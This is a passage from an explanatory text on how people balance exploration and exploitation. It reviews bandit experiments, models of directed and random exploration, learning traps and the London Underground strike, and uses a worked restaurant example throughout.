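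The evidence that people explore inefficiently is more consistent than the evidence on whether they explore too much or too little. People notice that information has value, and Boyce's players could even work out which of them ought to gather it. But when people choose something other than the option that looks best, they often do so at random or because they stick with their current option, and much of what they learn is about options they already know well. They earn less money as a result. The participants with boxes of tickets experimented several times more than an optimal player and still found the best box about ten percentage points less often.

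The tendency to repeat the last choice also makes it harder to measure information neglect from behaviour. With 4 visits left, the new restaurant is better by 0.033, so a switching penalty slightly larger than that would keep the diner at the old restaurant even if she gave information its full weight. With the illustrative penalty of 0.15 and α = 10, she would choose the old restaurant tonight with probability 0.76, close to the 0.73 for a diner who has no switching penalty but ignores information completely.

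## Exploring at random and exploring to learn

The diner who dislikes switching and the diner who ignores information behave alike with 4 visits left, but they would respond differently if the number of visits changed. The first diner gives information its full weight. With α = 10 and a switching penalty of 0.15, she tries the new restaurant with probability 0.08 when she has 1 visit left and 0.35 when she has 5. The diner who ignores information tries it with probability 0.27 in both cases, because she goes there only through noise in her choices.

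Psychologists vary the horizon in this way to separate two kinds of exploration. In directed exploration, people favour an option because they know less about it. In random exploration, their choices vary more, so they sometimes choose an unfamiliar option by chance. Random exploration can be useful. A diner who chooses more erratically in her first weeks in a city learns about more restaurants, without having to estimate what each visit would teach her.

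### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues built an experiment called the Horizon Task around this idea (*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, 2014). Krueger, Wilson and Cohen ran a version with 39 people and analysed the 34 who chose reliably better than chance (*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, 2017).

Each game has two slot machines. Each play gives between 1 and 99 points. A machine's points vary around an average that stays the same for the whole game, and the two machines' averages differ by 4 to 30 points.

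1. The computer dictates the first four choices. In equal-information games the participant plays each machine twice. In unequal-information games she plays one machine once and the other three times.
2. She then chooses freely, either once or six times. The display shows the length of the game from the start, so she knows which it will be.
3. The researchers compare her first free choice in short games with her first free choice in long ones.

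In unequal-information games, they count how often she picks the machine she has seen only once. Any increase when six choices remain measures directed exploration. In equal-information games, both machines would teach her the same amount, so a preference for information can't explain picking the one with the lower average. Any increase in those picks when six choices remain measures random exploration.

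The dictated choices remove a confound that affects most bandit experiments. A diner who chooses for herself returns to restaurants she liked and drops the others, so the ones she knows least about are mostly ones that disappointed her. When she avoids one of them, an observer can't tell whether she disliked the food or is avoiding it because she knows little about it. In the Horizon Task, the computer decides how often a participant sees each machine, regardless of what it pays. The confound returns once the participant starts choosing for herself, so only her first free choice counts.

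The short games supply a baseline. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, subtracting behaviour in those games controls for each person's attitude to ambiguity and for her ordinary variability. Someone who simply dislikes unknown odds, as Anderson suspected of his participants, should avoid the less known machine in short and long games alike. (The subtraction works only if her dislike stays the same when more choices remain.)

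### What changed with the horizon

Wilson and his co-authors found both kinds of exploration, since people with six choices ahead sought information more and chose more randomly. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* shows the same pattern in choice curves, which plot the probability of choosing a machine against its lead in average payoff so far. In unequal-information games, having more choices ahead shifts the curve sideways, because people accept a lower average from the machine they know less about. In equal-information games, it flattens the curve, because a given lead in payoff sways people less.

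Krueger and her co-authors also had participants play games in which every choice lost points. Both kinds of exploration were about as strong as in the games with gains. But in the games with losses, people also favoured the less known machine by an amount that was the same in short and long games. The researchers attribute this to beliefs, as participants seem to have expected unknown losses to be mild and unknown gains to be small. Without the comparison between short and long games, this optimism about losses would have looked like exploration.

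There is also some evidence that the two kinds of exploration depend on different brain processes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected directed exploration but not random exploration.

People who explore more when the horizon is longer give information some weight, but they may still give it too little. Take the diner without a switching penalty, again with α = 10. With 1 visit left, she tries the new restaurant 27% of the time, whatever weight she gives to information. With 5 visits left, she tries it 70% of the time if she gives information its full weight, and 48% of the time if she gives it half. An experimenter who saw the rise from 27% to 48% would correctly conclude that she explores to learn, even though she gives information only half its full weight.

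### A bonus and a slope in one formula

Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, separated the two kinds of exploration by looking at people's uncertainty itself, which changes as they try the options. He observed that an uncertainty bonus and random sampling from beliefs affect the choice curve differently. His hybrid model combines them. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters underlying human choice behavior*, which reuses data from 44 of his participants, gives it in this form, with one letter changed here to avoid a clash:

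P(left) = Φ( β × (Q_L − Q_R) ÷ √(σ_L² + σ_R²) + λ × (σ_L − σ_R) )

Q_L and Q_R are the person's estimates of the average payoffs on the left and right. σ_L and σ_R are the standard deviations of her beliefs, which measure how unsure she is of each estimate. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half.

The term with β comes from Thompson sampling. If her beliefs are bell-shaped, she draws a higher value for the left option with probability Φ(d), where d is the difference in estimates divided by the total uncertainty. This fraction is the term with β = 1. More total uncertainty shrinks it towards zero, which makes the choice more like a coin toss and the curve flatter. The term with λ adds a bonus for whichever option she knows less about, which moves the whole curve sideways.

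For the diner, the old restaurant has an estimate of 0.6 and no uncertainty, while the new one has an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. With β = 1 and no bonus, she tries the new place with probability 0.36. (Her belief is actually flat, not bell-shaped, so exact Thompson sampling would give 0.4.) After five good and five bad meals there, her estimate would still be 0.5, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.139 and the probability of choosing it to 0.24. If the new place looked better than the old one, greater uncertainty would instead make her less likely to go. A bonus favours the new place in either case, but λ must exceed 1.2 for her to choose the untried restaurant more than half the time.

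After each payoff, the model moves her estimate a fraction K = σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²) of the way towards that payoff, where τ² is the variance of the payoffs around their average. With the starting values in that reanalysis, σ² = 100 and τ² = 10, K is 0.91 on the first try and 0.48 on the second. K falls as her uncertainty falls, whereas the fraction is fixed in Hudja and Woods's biased reinforcement learning. The bonus depends on the same uncertainty.

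Gershman ran two experiments. In one, the payoffs of one option varied and those of the other were fixed. In the other experiment, both varied. Together, the experiments showed shifts in the curve and changes in its slope, and the hybrid fit the data best.

Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave Gershman's task to a larger sample and added a term to the model for the plain difference between the estimates. The weight on the uncertainty bonus was 0.10 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12), so the bonus is small but clearly present. The weight on the term for total uncertainty was 0.60 (0.56 to 0.65). The weight on the plain difference was close to zero, but this is harder to interpret. When Witte and her co-authors simulated data and refitted the model, the fitted values of that weight and the total-uncertainty weight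 had a correlation of −0.79. This means it is hard to separate noise that grows with uncertainty from noise that is always there with this model.

Gershman's formula also has no horizon term. The bonus is the same on the last choice as on the first, so λ reflects both the value of learning and any other reason the person has to like or dislike the unknown.

### Looking one step ahead

Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, tested a rule that does depend on the horizon. They used data from 451 people at the University of Amsterdam, each of whom played 20 problems with four options and 15 choices. Success rates stayed fixed within a problem. They paired different ways of learning with different ways of choosing, and compared how well each pair predicted individual choices in problems not used for fitting.

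The best combination paired forgetful learning with a rule called the knowledge gradient. A forgetful learner believes that before each choice, an option keeps its old success rate with some probability p and otherwise gets a new one. If p were 0.8, the diner's estimate for her old restaurant would fall from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58 before her next visit. A forgetful learner therefore gives old experience less weight and never becomes certain of any option's success rate.

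The knowledge gradient values information as if the present choice were the last one made to learn anything. With n choices left, the score of an option is

expected payoff + (n − 1) × (expected best estimate after trying it − best estimate now)

If we ignore forgetting, the diner's highest estimate for any restaurant is now 0.6. A meal at the new restaurant raises it to 2/3 if the meal is good and leaves it at 0.6 if the meal is bad. The average is 0.633, so each later visit gains 0.033 on average.

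| Visits left | Full value of information | Value under the knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.187 | 0.133 |

She gives up 0.1 on the first visit, so with 4 visits left she is exactly indifferent, and with 5 she goes. The best plan is to go even with 4, but her rule leaves out what a second experimental meal could teach her after a good first one. She is more willing to explore when more visits remain, as she should be. She still explores slightly too little, even though she neither dislikes the unknown nor ignores information.

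Zhang and Yu's result is good evidence against some cruder accounts. Their combination predicted choices better than optimal learning and planning, win-stay lose-shift, and a rule that picks the best-looking option but chooses at random a fixed share of the time. But none of these alternatives included a general reluctance to switch, which fitted many of Hudja and Woods's participants. The knowledge gradient might have done well partly because the alternatives were weak.

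### Choosing in a hurry

If weighing uncertainty takes effort, people should do less of it when they have little time. Wu, Schulz and colleagues tested this with 99 people online in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (2022). Each person played 40 rounds of 20 choices among four options. In some rounds they could take as long as they liked, and in others they had 400 milliseconds per choice and earned nothing if they missed the deadline.

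The odds of repeating the previous choice were 1.4 times as high under time pressure as with unlimited time. In rounds where all four options had the same average payoff, the odds of choosing the one with the most variable payoffs were 1.44 times as high with unlimited time as under pressure. On its own, that difference could reflect a taste for gambling, since an option with more variable payoffs is riskier as well as slower to learn about. Wu and colleagues also modelled each person's uncertainty from choice to choice, and found that time pressure made people less drawn to uncertain options, especially early in a round.

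Hurried people also paid less attention to payoffs, yet their choices became less varied because they repeated themselves more. Less attention to payoffs alone would have spread their choices more evenly over the four options. A Boltzmann model can't make choices both less sensitive to payoffs and less varied by adjusting α, since lowering α makes them less sensitive but more varied.

### How stable the measures are

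We can't tell from an average tendency to seek information whether some people reliably seek more of it than others. Witte and her co-authors had 175 people complete three tasks twice, six weeks apart: the Horizon Task, Gershman's two-armed task and a "restless" bandit, in which four options drift up and down in value over 200 choices. They measured stability with a statistic that is close to 1 when people keep their positions relative to one another and close to 0 when they don't.

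| Task | Stability of directed exploration | Average directed exploration, first and second session |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Task | 0.30 | 0.81, 1.18 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.51 | 0.10, 0.13 |
| Restless bandit | 0.51 | −0.41, −0.47 |

(The averages are on different scales, so only their signs and their change between sessions are comparable.)

The group results for directed exploration held up well, but the ranking of individuals did not. The Horizon Task does worst partly because its score is the difference between two noisy measures. Its measure of random exploration was even less stable, at 0.11, and the average effect disappeared in the second session, when people weighed payoffs about equally in short and long games.

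A person's score in one task did not predict her score in another well, either. Directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed and restless tasks, but the Horizon Task correlated with the other two at only 0.12 and 0.17. How often people switched options, a much cruder measure, was more stable than any model parameter.

With simpler models, Witte and colleagues did find a common factor for directed exploration across the three tasks. It correlated strongly with working memory, but not significantly with how exploratory people said they were. It also had no significant link to anxiety, although Fan, Gershman and Phelps had found one across two studies with 985 people in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*. A diner's score in a laboratory game is therefore a poor guide to how she will treat a new restaurant. It may be a better measure of how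 well she keeps track of several options at once.

### When people avoid uncertainty

In the restless bandit the average is negative, so the same people who tended to choose less known options in the other two tasks tended to avoid them in this one. This may be partly because people are reluctant to switch. When every option's payoff drifts, the most uncertain option is usually the one a person has not chosen for longest. The model of this task had no separate term for repeating a choice, so habit would look like avoidance of uncertainty.

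An experiment that paid people nothing while they explored suggests that habit is not the whole explanation. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people drew cards from four tables, each with two decks, to learn how the decks differed in their mix of blue and orange cards. On each draw they had to choose between two of the tables. A test that paid for correct answers came at an unpredictable point after the tenth draw.

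When people were fairly sure about both tables, they chose the one they were less sure about, as they should. When they were very unsure about both, they strongly preferred the one they knew better, which slowed their learning. People who were more drawn to uncertainty at the easier moments did better on the test, but those who avoided it at the harder moments did no worse. With eight decks to remember, avoiding uncertainty may have been a sensible way to save effort. Someone new to a city with dozens of unknown restaurants could settle on one for a while for the same reason, then try others later.

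### Sampling when it costs nothing

The usual explanation for poor exploration is that exploring costs money. In *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off*, Alméras, Chambon and Wyart (2026) compared the same people with and without that cost. Participants drew coloured shapes from two options, each of which produced mostly blue or mostly orange. In one condition, they earned rewards for drawing a target colour. In another, they only had to say at the end which colour went with an option, and they did not know whether they would get 8, 12, 16 or 20 draws. The researchers analysed data from 27 people, then repeated the analysis on new data, again from 27 people.

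The best strategy in the second condition is always to draw from the option whose colour is less certain. People favoured that option only later in the sequence. At first they drew several times in a row from one option and then several times from the other. Between the second and fifth draws they favoured the option they were surer of, and did so more than when they were earning rewards. When rewards were at stake, Alméras and colleagues found no reliable preference for the less certain option at any stage.

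So people repeat their choices even when another draw from the same option earns nothing extra. This probably did them little harm here, since nobody had to answer before the eighth draw and they had time to sample both options. Repetition does more harm to someone who may have to stop after two or three tries.

People may also seek novelty rather than information. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, a model in which people seek novelty predicted most participants' choices better than one in which they seek information. The two usually go together, but a diner drawn to novelty would try a new restaurant even on her last night in town, when nothing she learns can help her.

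### What noise alone leaves out

People respond to the value of information, but incompletely. They seek it more when they can use it for longer, which someone who considered only the immediate payoff would not do. But they look only part of the way ahead, stop making the effort when hurried, and avoid uncertainty when there is too much of it. Hudja and Woods's participants rarely chose the box they knew less about, even when its expected payoff was no lower.

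An observer whose model includes only noise has to explain all of this as carelessness. Suppose the observer fits Boltzmann choice to the diner who gives information half its weight, with expected payoffs of 0.6 for the familiar restaurant and 0.5 for the new one. With 1 visit left, she tries the new restaurant 27% of the time, which fits α = 10. With 5 visits left, she tries it 48% of the time, which fits only if α falls to about 0.65. The observer would conclude that having more dinners ahead of her made her far more erratic. If she gave information its full weight, she would try the new restaurant 70% of the time, and no value of α would fit, because under Boltzmann choice the option with the lower expected payoff is never chosen more than half the time. The observer would have to conclude that she expected better food at the new restaurant.

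The model would also mispredict her choices if she were offered a third restaurant, where she has eaten for years and knows that exactly half the meals are good. With 5 visits left, the half-weight diner would choose it over her usual place 27% of the time, since she has nothing to learn there. A noise-only model fitted to her visits to the new restaurant would predict 48%, because it treats a known 50% chance of a good meal the same as an uncertain one.

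## Giving up after few or unlucky trials

People who try new things also learn from the results whether exploring is worthwhile. A diner who disliked seven of eight new restaurants may decide that new restaurants are a waste of an evening, even if the other one is now her favourite. In many of the experiments described so far, participants knew how the computer had set the payoffs, so they had little need to judge exploration by its results. Outside the laboratory, people usually have only their own experience to go on. They may remember only part of it, and their earlier choices determined what they experienced.

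### Rare treasures and rare disasters

In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev (2013) gave 20 students at the Technion in Israel a grid of 144 unmarked keys. The students pressed one key on each of 100 trials. A key won or lost money the first time a student pressed it and paid nothing after that, so exploring meant pressing a new key. All the students played two games, half in each order, and nobody told them how the payoffs worked.

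In the Rare Treasures game, a new key lost 1 shekel nine times out of ten and won 10 shekels otherwise, for an average gain of 0.1. The best strategy was to press a new key every time. In the Rare Disasters game, a new key usually won 1 shekel but lost 10 one time in ten, for an average loss of 0.1, so the best strategy was to keep pressing familiar keys.

By the last 20 trials, students were pressing new keys 31% of the time in the Rare Treasures game, where exploring paid, and 69% of the time in the Rare Disasters game, where it lost money. Fifteen of the 20 students explored more in Rare Disasters, and only two explored more in Rare Treasures.

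The students could not have been sure which game was which. Payoffs varied so much that even after 80 new keys, the average payoff would have had a standard error of about 0.37 shekels, several times larger than the 0.1 they needed to detect. A student who stopped exploring in the Rare Treasures game may therefore have had a reasonable but false belief. But uncertainty does not explain why the students explored less in the Rare Treasures game than in the Rare Disasters game, since their own results from exploring had been better in the Rare Treasures game. Before the last 20 trials, new keys had paid them 0.08 shekels on average in that game and had cost them 0.32 in the Rare Disasters game.

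### Noise or small samples

Zwick and colleagues had found that people searched too little when searching was free and too much when it was costly. Random error could produce both results, because any error reduces exploration when people should explore on every trial and increases it when they should never explore. Teodorescu and Erev call this explanation "mere noise". If it were right, the students' exploration rates in the different games would have been too close together, but they would still have explored more in the Rare Treasures game, and they explored less.

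Teodorescu and Erev's own explanation is that people rely on small samples of their experience. Suppose a student recalls five payoffs from new keys, drawn at random from a long history. The chance that none of them is the rare payoff is 0.9⁵, or 59%. She would then remember five losses in the Rare Treasures game and press a familiar key, but remember five wins in the Rare Disasters game and press a new one. If her sample includes a treasure, its average is positive and she explores.

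| Payoffs recalled | Presses a new key, Rare Treasures | Presses a new key, Rare Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 8 | 57% | 43% |

The order is wrong when a student recalls six or fewer payoffs and right when they recall seven or more, because a sample of at least seven will probably include a rare payoff. The explanation therefore works only if many people use quite small samples.

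Three common explanations of under-exploration fit these results poorly. Risk aversion, dislike of losses and attachment to the familiar would each have kept students on the keys they knew in the Rare Disasters game, but students mostly pressed new ones.

### Fixed payoffs and the explorative sampler

Noise could still be part of the explanation, so Teodorescu and Erev ran a second study in which small samples could not mislead anyone. Another 20 students played four games with 120 keys. Familiar keys again paid nothing. Within each game, every new key paid the same amount, which was +1, 0, −1 or −10, so one remembered payoff was as informative as a hundred.

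Students pressed new keys more than half the time at the start of all four games. By the last 20 trials, the rate was 74.5% when new keys paid 1, 44% when they paid nothing, 13% when they cost 1 and 17% when they cost 10. The students had learned whether exploring paid, but those who gained from every new key still pressed old ones about a quarter of the time. They may have been checking whether old keys had changed, or may have mistaken old keys for new ones. In the two games where new keys cost money, exploration fell faster than it would have if students had kept pressing keys at random at a constant rate. This suggests that their random-looking choices were partly an attempt to gather information early on.

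Teodorescu and Erev combined the two ingredients in a model they call the explorative sampler. On each trial, a person first either collects data or relies on past results. The probability that she collects data on trial t of a game with T trials is

P(collect) = C^((t − 1)/T)

C is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. The probability is 1 on the first trial and falls almost to C by the last, and it falls more slowly in a longer game. When collecting data, she picks any key at random. Otherwise she recalls S payoffs from new keys and S from familiar keys, and chooses the kind with the higher average. Teodorescu and Erev got the best fit by letting C range from 0 to 0.25 and S from 1 to 8 across people. (Random choice is a simplification, since most students sometimes worked through the keys in order.)

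The model has to include both small samples and data collection to match how people behave. With very large samples, so that only noise causes errors, it predicts that people would explore less than half the time by the end of the Rare Disasters game. With small samples but no data collection, it wrongly predicts little exploration at the start of the games where new keys cost money.

Teodorescu and Erev had chosen the model's settings to fit these results, so they tested its predictions on 40 new students and ten new games, with payoffs that a computer had picked largely at random. In five games exploring was slightly better than staying, and in the other five it was slightly worse. The predicted and observed rates of exploration correlated at 0.94. In the most extreme games, students explored on 70% of trials where exploring usually paid but lost on average, and on 37% where it usually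 disappointed but gained on average. In the second half of the games, they made the better choice 66% of the time when the usual result of exploring favoured that choice, and 32% when it favoured the worse one.

The high correlation is weaker support for the full model than it seems, because exploration correlated even more closely, at 0.96, with the probability that a new key would beat a familiar one. However, a model that simply matches this probability cannot explain why people explore so much early on. The evidence that people respond to how often exploring works is therefore stronger than the evidence for the full model's account of how they do it.

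People do not always give up when most new options disappoint. Cohen and Teodorescu (2021), in *On the Effect of Practice on Exploration and Exploitation of Options*, changed the task so that a treasure could pay repeatedly if the player left it alone for three trials. The best strategy they simulated was to find four treasures and then rotate between them. This required pressing new keys on 27% of trials and earned 4.3 points per trial. Participants pressed new keys on more than 80% of trials and earned about half a point or less per trial. According to Cohen and Teodorescu, participants appeared to explore too many options because they explored too few strategies. When another group had to reuse familiar keys on some practice trials, its earnings later rose to about 1 point per trial.

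### The hot stove effect

The students in the Rare Treasures game found treasures but gave them too little weight. People who use everything they have seen can also go wrong, because they stop learning about an option once they avoid it.

If the diner has an unlucky first meal at a good restaurant, she will underrate it and stay away, so she won't discover her mistake. She would discover the opposite mistake, overrating a bad restaurant after a lucky first meal, because she would go back. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They showed that it biases learners against risky and novel options. A person who avoids such options may therefore seem to dislike risk or change when she has only repeated what worked for her.

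Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. Someone who half forgets a bad meal may give the restaurant a second chance, but she will also go back to restaurants that really are bad.

A person can underestimate an option without avoiding it altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's payoffs have a bell-shaped distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two tries average +1, ten more tries bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one more try brings it up only to −2/3. Lucky and unlucky starts are equally common, so the learner's final average is too low overall, with a mean of −0.141, and it is negative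 59% of the time. She weighs every payoff equally, but her estimate is biased because early results decide how much more she samples.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* simulated a learner that kept a running score for each option and chose between them using a Boltzmann rule. The learner avoided a worthwhile risky option mainly when it gave recent payoffs a lot of weight or when its choices contained little noise. A noisier learner returns to the option by accident and corrects its mistake. Teodorescu and Erev found only a weak hot stove effect in their data, since students reacted about equally to rare gains and rare losses.

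Two other experiments suggest limits. In *The road not taken*, participants formed mistaken first impressions and then sampled freely, and by the end their errors no longer differed reliably from zero. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people adapted more slowly when an option improved than when one got worse. When they saw only the results of their own choices, they later chose the better option 44% of the time after an improvement and 67% after a decline. When they saw the results of both options, the rates still differed, at 52% and 64%, so missing information was only part of the reason.

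### Learning traps

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. The hot stove effect creates one kind, but they studied another, in which a person generalises from a few bad results to options she has never tried.

*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) describes a task in which participants saw bees that varied in four features and decided whether to harvest honey from each. Harvesting from a friendly bee earned 1 point, and harvesting from a dangerous one lost 3. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features. For example, six-legged striped bees might be dangerous while six-legged spotted ones were friendly. Participants who could learn a bee's type only by harvesting from it mostly settled on a simpler rule, such as avoiding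 every bee with six legs, and fewer than a quarter learned the full rule. When participants saw the type of every bee, including those they avoided, most learned the full rule.

The simple rule is hard to unlearn because it never leads to a loss. In each set of 16 bees, 12 are friendly. Someone who avoids all the six-legged ones approaches eight bees, all friendly, and earns 8 points. The full rule would have earned her 12, but she never learns that four of the bees she avoided were friendly. A diner could fall into the same trap by deciding after two poor dinners that she dislikes all restaurants with set menus. Rich and Gureckis found that people kept falling into the trap despite several interventions the researchers had expected to help, and Liu et al. (2025) add that people caught in it often don't notice when the rewards later change.

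Li and colleagues divided 215 new participants between the original payoffs and reversed ones, in which most bees took away 1 point and the rare combination gave 3. They found the trap again with the original payoffs. Among participants who learned only from the bees they approached, those with the reversed payoffs had eight times the odds of following the full rule rather than a simple one in the final test. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay closer attention. Another possible explanation is that the reversed payoffs gave participants more evidence that the simple rule was incomplete. Someone following that rule with the reversed payoffs approaches all the six-legged bees and loses a point on half of them, whereas with the original payoffs she avoids the bees that would reveal her mistake.

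Willingness to explore seems to help. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and early school-aged children explored more than adults in a task with this kind of trap, and learned the task's true structure better.

### The best plan can end in a false belief

Even someone who remembers everything and plans perfectly can stop exploring while still holding a false belief. Suppose the diner has 10 visits left. The best plan starts at the new restaurant and yields 6.37 good meals on average, compared with 6 from staying at the old one. Suppose her first meal at the new restaurant is bad. Her belief about its success rate θ now has density 2(1 − θ) and mean 1/3, and she has 9 visits left.

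If she goes back, she gives up 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267 of a good meal on that visit. To find the most she could gain, suppose that a second meal told her the success rate exactly. She would then keep going to the new restaurant only if θ were above 0.6. Her expected gain on each later visit would be

∫ (θ − 0.6) × 2(1 − θ) dθ, from θ = 0.6 to 1, which is 0.0213

She would learn less from an actual second meal, so no plan can gain more than this per visit. She would have 8 visits left after going back, so the total gain is at most 8 × 0.0213 = 0.171. This is less than the 0.267 she gives up, so she should not return. Returning later would be no better, because she would have fewer visits left on which to use what she learned.

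Now suppose the new restaurant's true rate is 80%. One diner in five will have a bad first meal there and, following the best plan, never go back. These diners miss an average of 0.2 good meals per visit over their 9 remaining visits, or 1.8 in total. Others leave later, for example after one good meal followed by two bad ones. Backward induction over all 10 visits shows that 32% of diners who follow the best plan abandon the new restaurant at some point. They have not under-explored, since they made the best choices they could with the information they had.

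Even with endless dinners, she might never learn the truth if she values later ones less. With γ = 0.9, all visits after the next one together count 9 times as much as the next one, so the most she could gain by going back is 9 × 0.0213 = 0.192, which is still less than 0.267. The economist Michael Rothschild showed more generally, in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), that a seller who discounts future profits and experiments optimally with a fixed set of prices may never learn the truth about demand.

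These errors tend towards pessimism, even though they average out. If diners with 10 visits face new restaurants of every quality, and all follow the best plan, their final estimates average 50%. But 58% of them end with an estimate below 50%, because half leave after a bad first meal and another twelfth leave after one good meal and two bad ones. High estimates among the rest balance the average. Denrell proves a similar result for Bayesian learners with bell-shaped beliefs and payoffs who sample more when their first impression is better. Their beliefs are right on average, but most underestimate the option.

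### Preferences that people never discover

An unlucky meal caused the diner's error, but a person can also miss something she would like because she never tries it. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) gives the example of one of its authors, who expected to dislike celeriac but liked it when she tried it. Without some inducement to taste it, she might never have found out.

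In their model, a person called Alice has fixed tastes but does not know them. She learns exactly how much she likes something the first time she consumes a reasonable amount of it, so bad luck cannot mislead her. She also plans ahead and never forgets. These assumptions make learning as easy as possible, except that trying enough of a good to learn from it costs money she could have spent on something else. Alice therefore tries an unfamiliar good only if the expected benefit to her later choices is worth that cost.

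A consumer will eventually try a good that she expects to be better than the alternative that is always available, provided she can afford it and lives long enough. She may never try one that she expects to be worse, however long she lives. She is less likely to discover her tastes if she is impatient, poor or averse to risk, or has little time left. The goods she misses tend to be expensive or rarely available, to require a large first purchase, to make a poor first impression, or to compete with attractive alternatives. Uncertainty makes her more likely to try a good that she expects to dislike, since she might be wrong about it, but can put her off one that she expects to like.

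In the 2019 version of their paper, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig report an online experiment with 646 people in the United States. Participants spent a small budget in each of 10 or 20 rounds on bread, which was always available and worth 65 points, or on ten imaginary fruits worth between 50 and 80. Each fruit appeared in only some rounds. Participants began with a rough guess of each fruit's value and learned the true value by buying one unit.

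Most people tried most of the fruits, but only half had tried all of them after 20 rounds, and only 16% had after 10. As the theory predicts, people were less likely to have tried fruits that appeared rarely, had low starting guesses or competed with better-looking ones. People with smaller budgets or fewer rounds also tried less. If people were forward-looking, those with 20 rounds should have been keener to experiment at the start than those with 10, but they tried fewer of the available fruits in the first round.

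Participants' starting guesses were about right on average, but by round 20 they undervalued the fruits they had still not tried by an average of about 15 points. This happened because they had bought the fruits they overrated and corrected those errors.

In the last of 20 rounds, participants earned 95.4% of what they could have earned if they had known all the values. Delaney and colleagues take this as evidence that undiscovered preferences can reduce welfare permanently. But ordinary mistakes probably account for some of the remaining loss, since 21% of choices across the experiment went to a good that the participant already knew to be worse than another one on offer. Trying new fruit also becomes less worthwhile as the game nears its end, so even a good explorer would try fewer new ones.

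Delaney and colleagues also estimated how many people were stuck after 20 rounds, meaning they had tried everything they had reason to try but had still missed a fruit better than bread. The estimate was 33% if people consider only immediate payoffs, and 12% if they give generous weight to what they could learn.

Stable choices are therefore poor evidence that people know what they like. Three quarters of the participants who had 20 rounds bought nothing new in the last five, although 42% of that group had not yet tried every fruit better than bread.

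## Evidence from everyday choices

Delaney and colleagues had set the value of every fruit, so they could measure what their participants had missed. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how much a person would like something she has never tried. But sometimes an event forces people to try an unfamiliar option, and researchers can see how many of them go back to the old one afterwards.

### A strike on the London Underground

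On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow commuters before, during and after the strike. Their sample was 18,113 people who had taken the Underground between 7 and 10 a.m. on every normal working day in a four-week period, and on at least one strike day. They defined a person's usual journey as the pair of entry and exit stations she had used most often before the strike.

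Before the strike, commuters made their usual journey on about 84% of mornings. Afterwards, that share fell by 5.7 percentage points more among people who had used different stations during the strike than among those who had not. Larcom and his co-authors found a similar gap among the most regular commuters, who had made the same journey every morning before the strike. On the last working day in the data, the share travelling differently was 5.4 points higher among those who had changed stations during the strike than among those who had not.

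Some people may have changed stations for reasons unrelated to the strike. A parent who had just started taking a child to nursery would travel differently both during the strike and after it. Someone with an irregular routine might look regular for a fortnight by chance, then travel differently in both of the following weeks.

Commuters did not choose which stations closed, so a comparison based on closures avoids this problem. People whose usual entry or exit station closed were only 0.9 percentage points less likely than others to return to their old journey. That figure is probably too low, because the records don't include where people changed trains, so commuters who had to find another route when their connecting station closed are counted as unaffected. The estimate is 2.1 points for people who travelled on a single line and so had no connection to lose, though they also had fewer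 alternatives to discover. The strike therefore seems to have moved a few commuters in every hundred to a new journey, and the exact number depends heavily on who is counted as having been forced to explore.

### What a lasting switch reveals

All the stations were open again on 7 February, after the strike. A commuter who still avoided her old route presumably preferred the new one, which she could have tried before the strike. Larcom and colleagues infer that she had failed to find her best route.

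She may still have explored as much as she should have. Suppose the diner has 3 visits left and her usual restaurant closes for tonight only. She was right to avoid the new restaurant, since she could expect 1.8 good meals by staying with her usual one and only 1.783 by trying the new one. The closure forces her to try the new one. If the meal is good, which has probability one half, she will go back tomorrow even though her usual restaurant has reopened. Half of such diners would therefore switch after a closure, although none of them had explored too little.

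To show under-exploration, researchers need to compare the average gain from a trial with what people lose by trying. Larcom and colleagues estimated that people who changed stations during the strike cut their later travel time by about 1% relative to others. On a 32-minute journey, this saves about 20 seconds each way, or 40 seconds a day. Each of their journeys had taken 4.5 minutes longer on strike days, so they lost 18 minutes over two days of travelling both ways. Saving 40 seconds a day, they would recover that time in about 27 working days.

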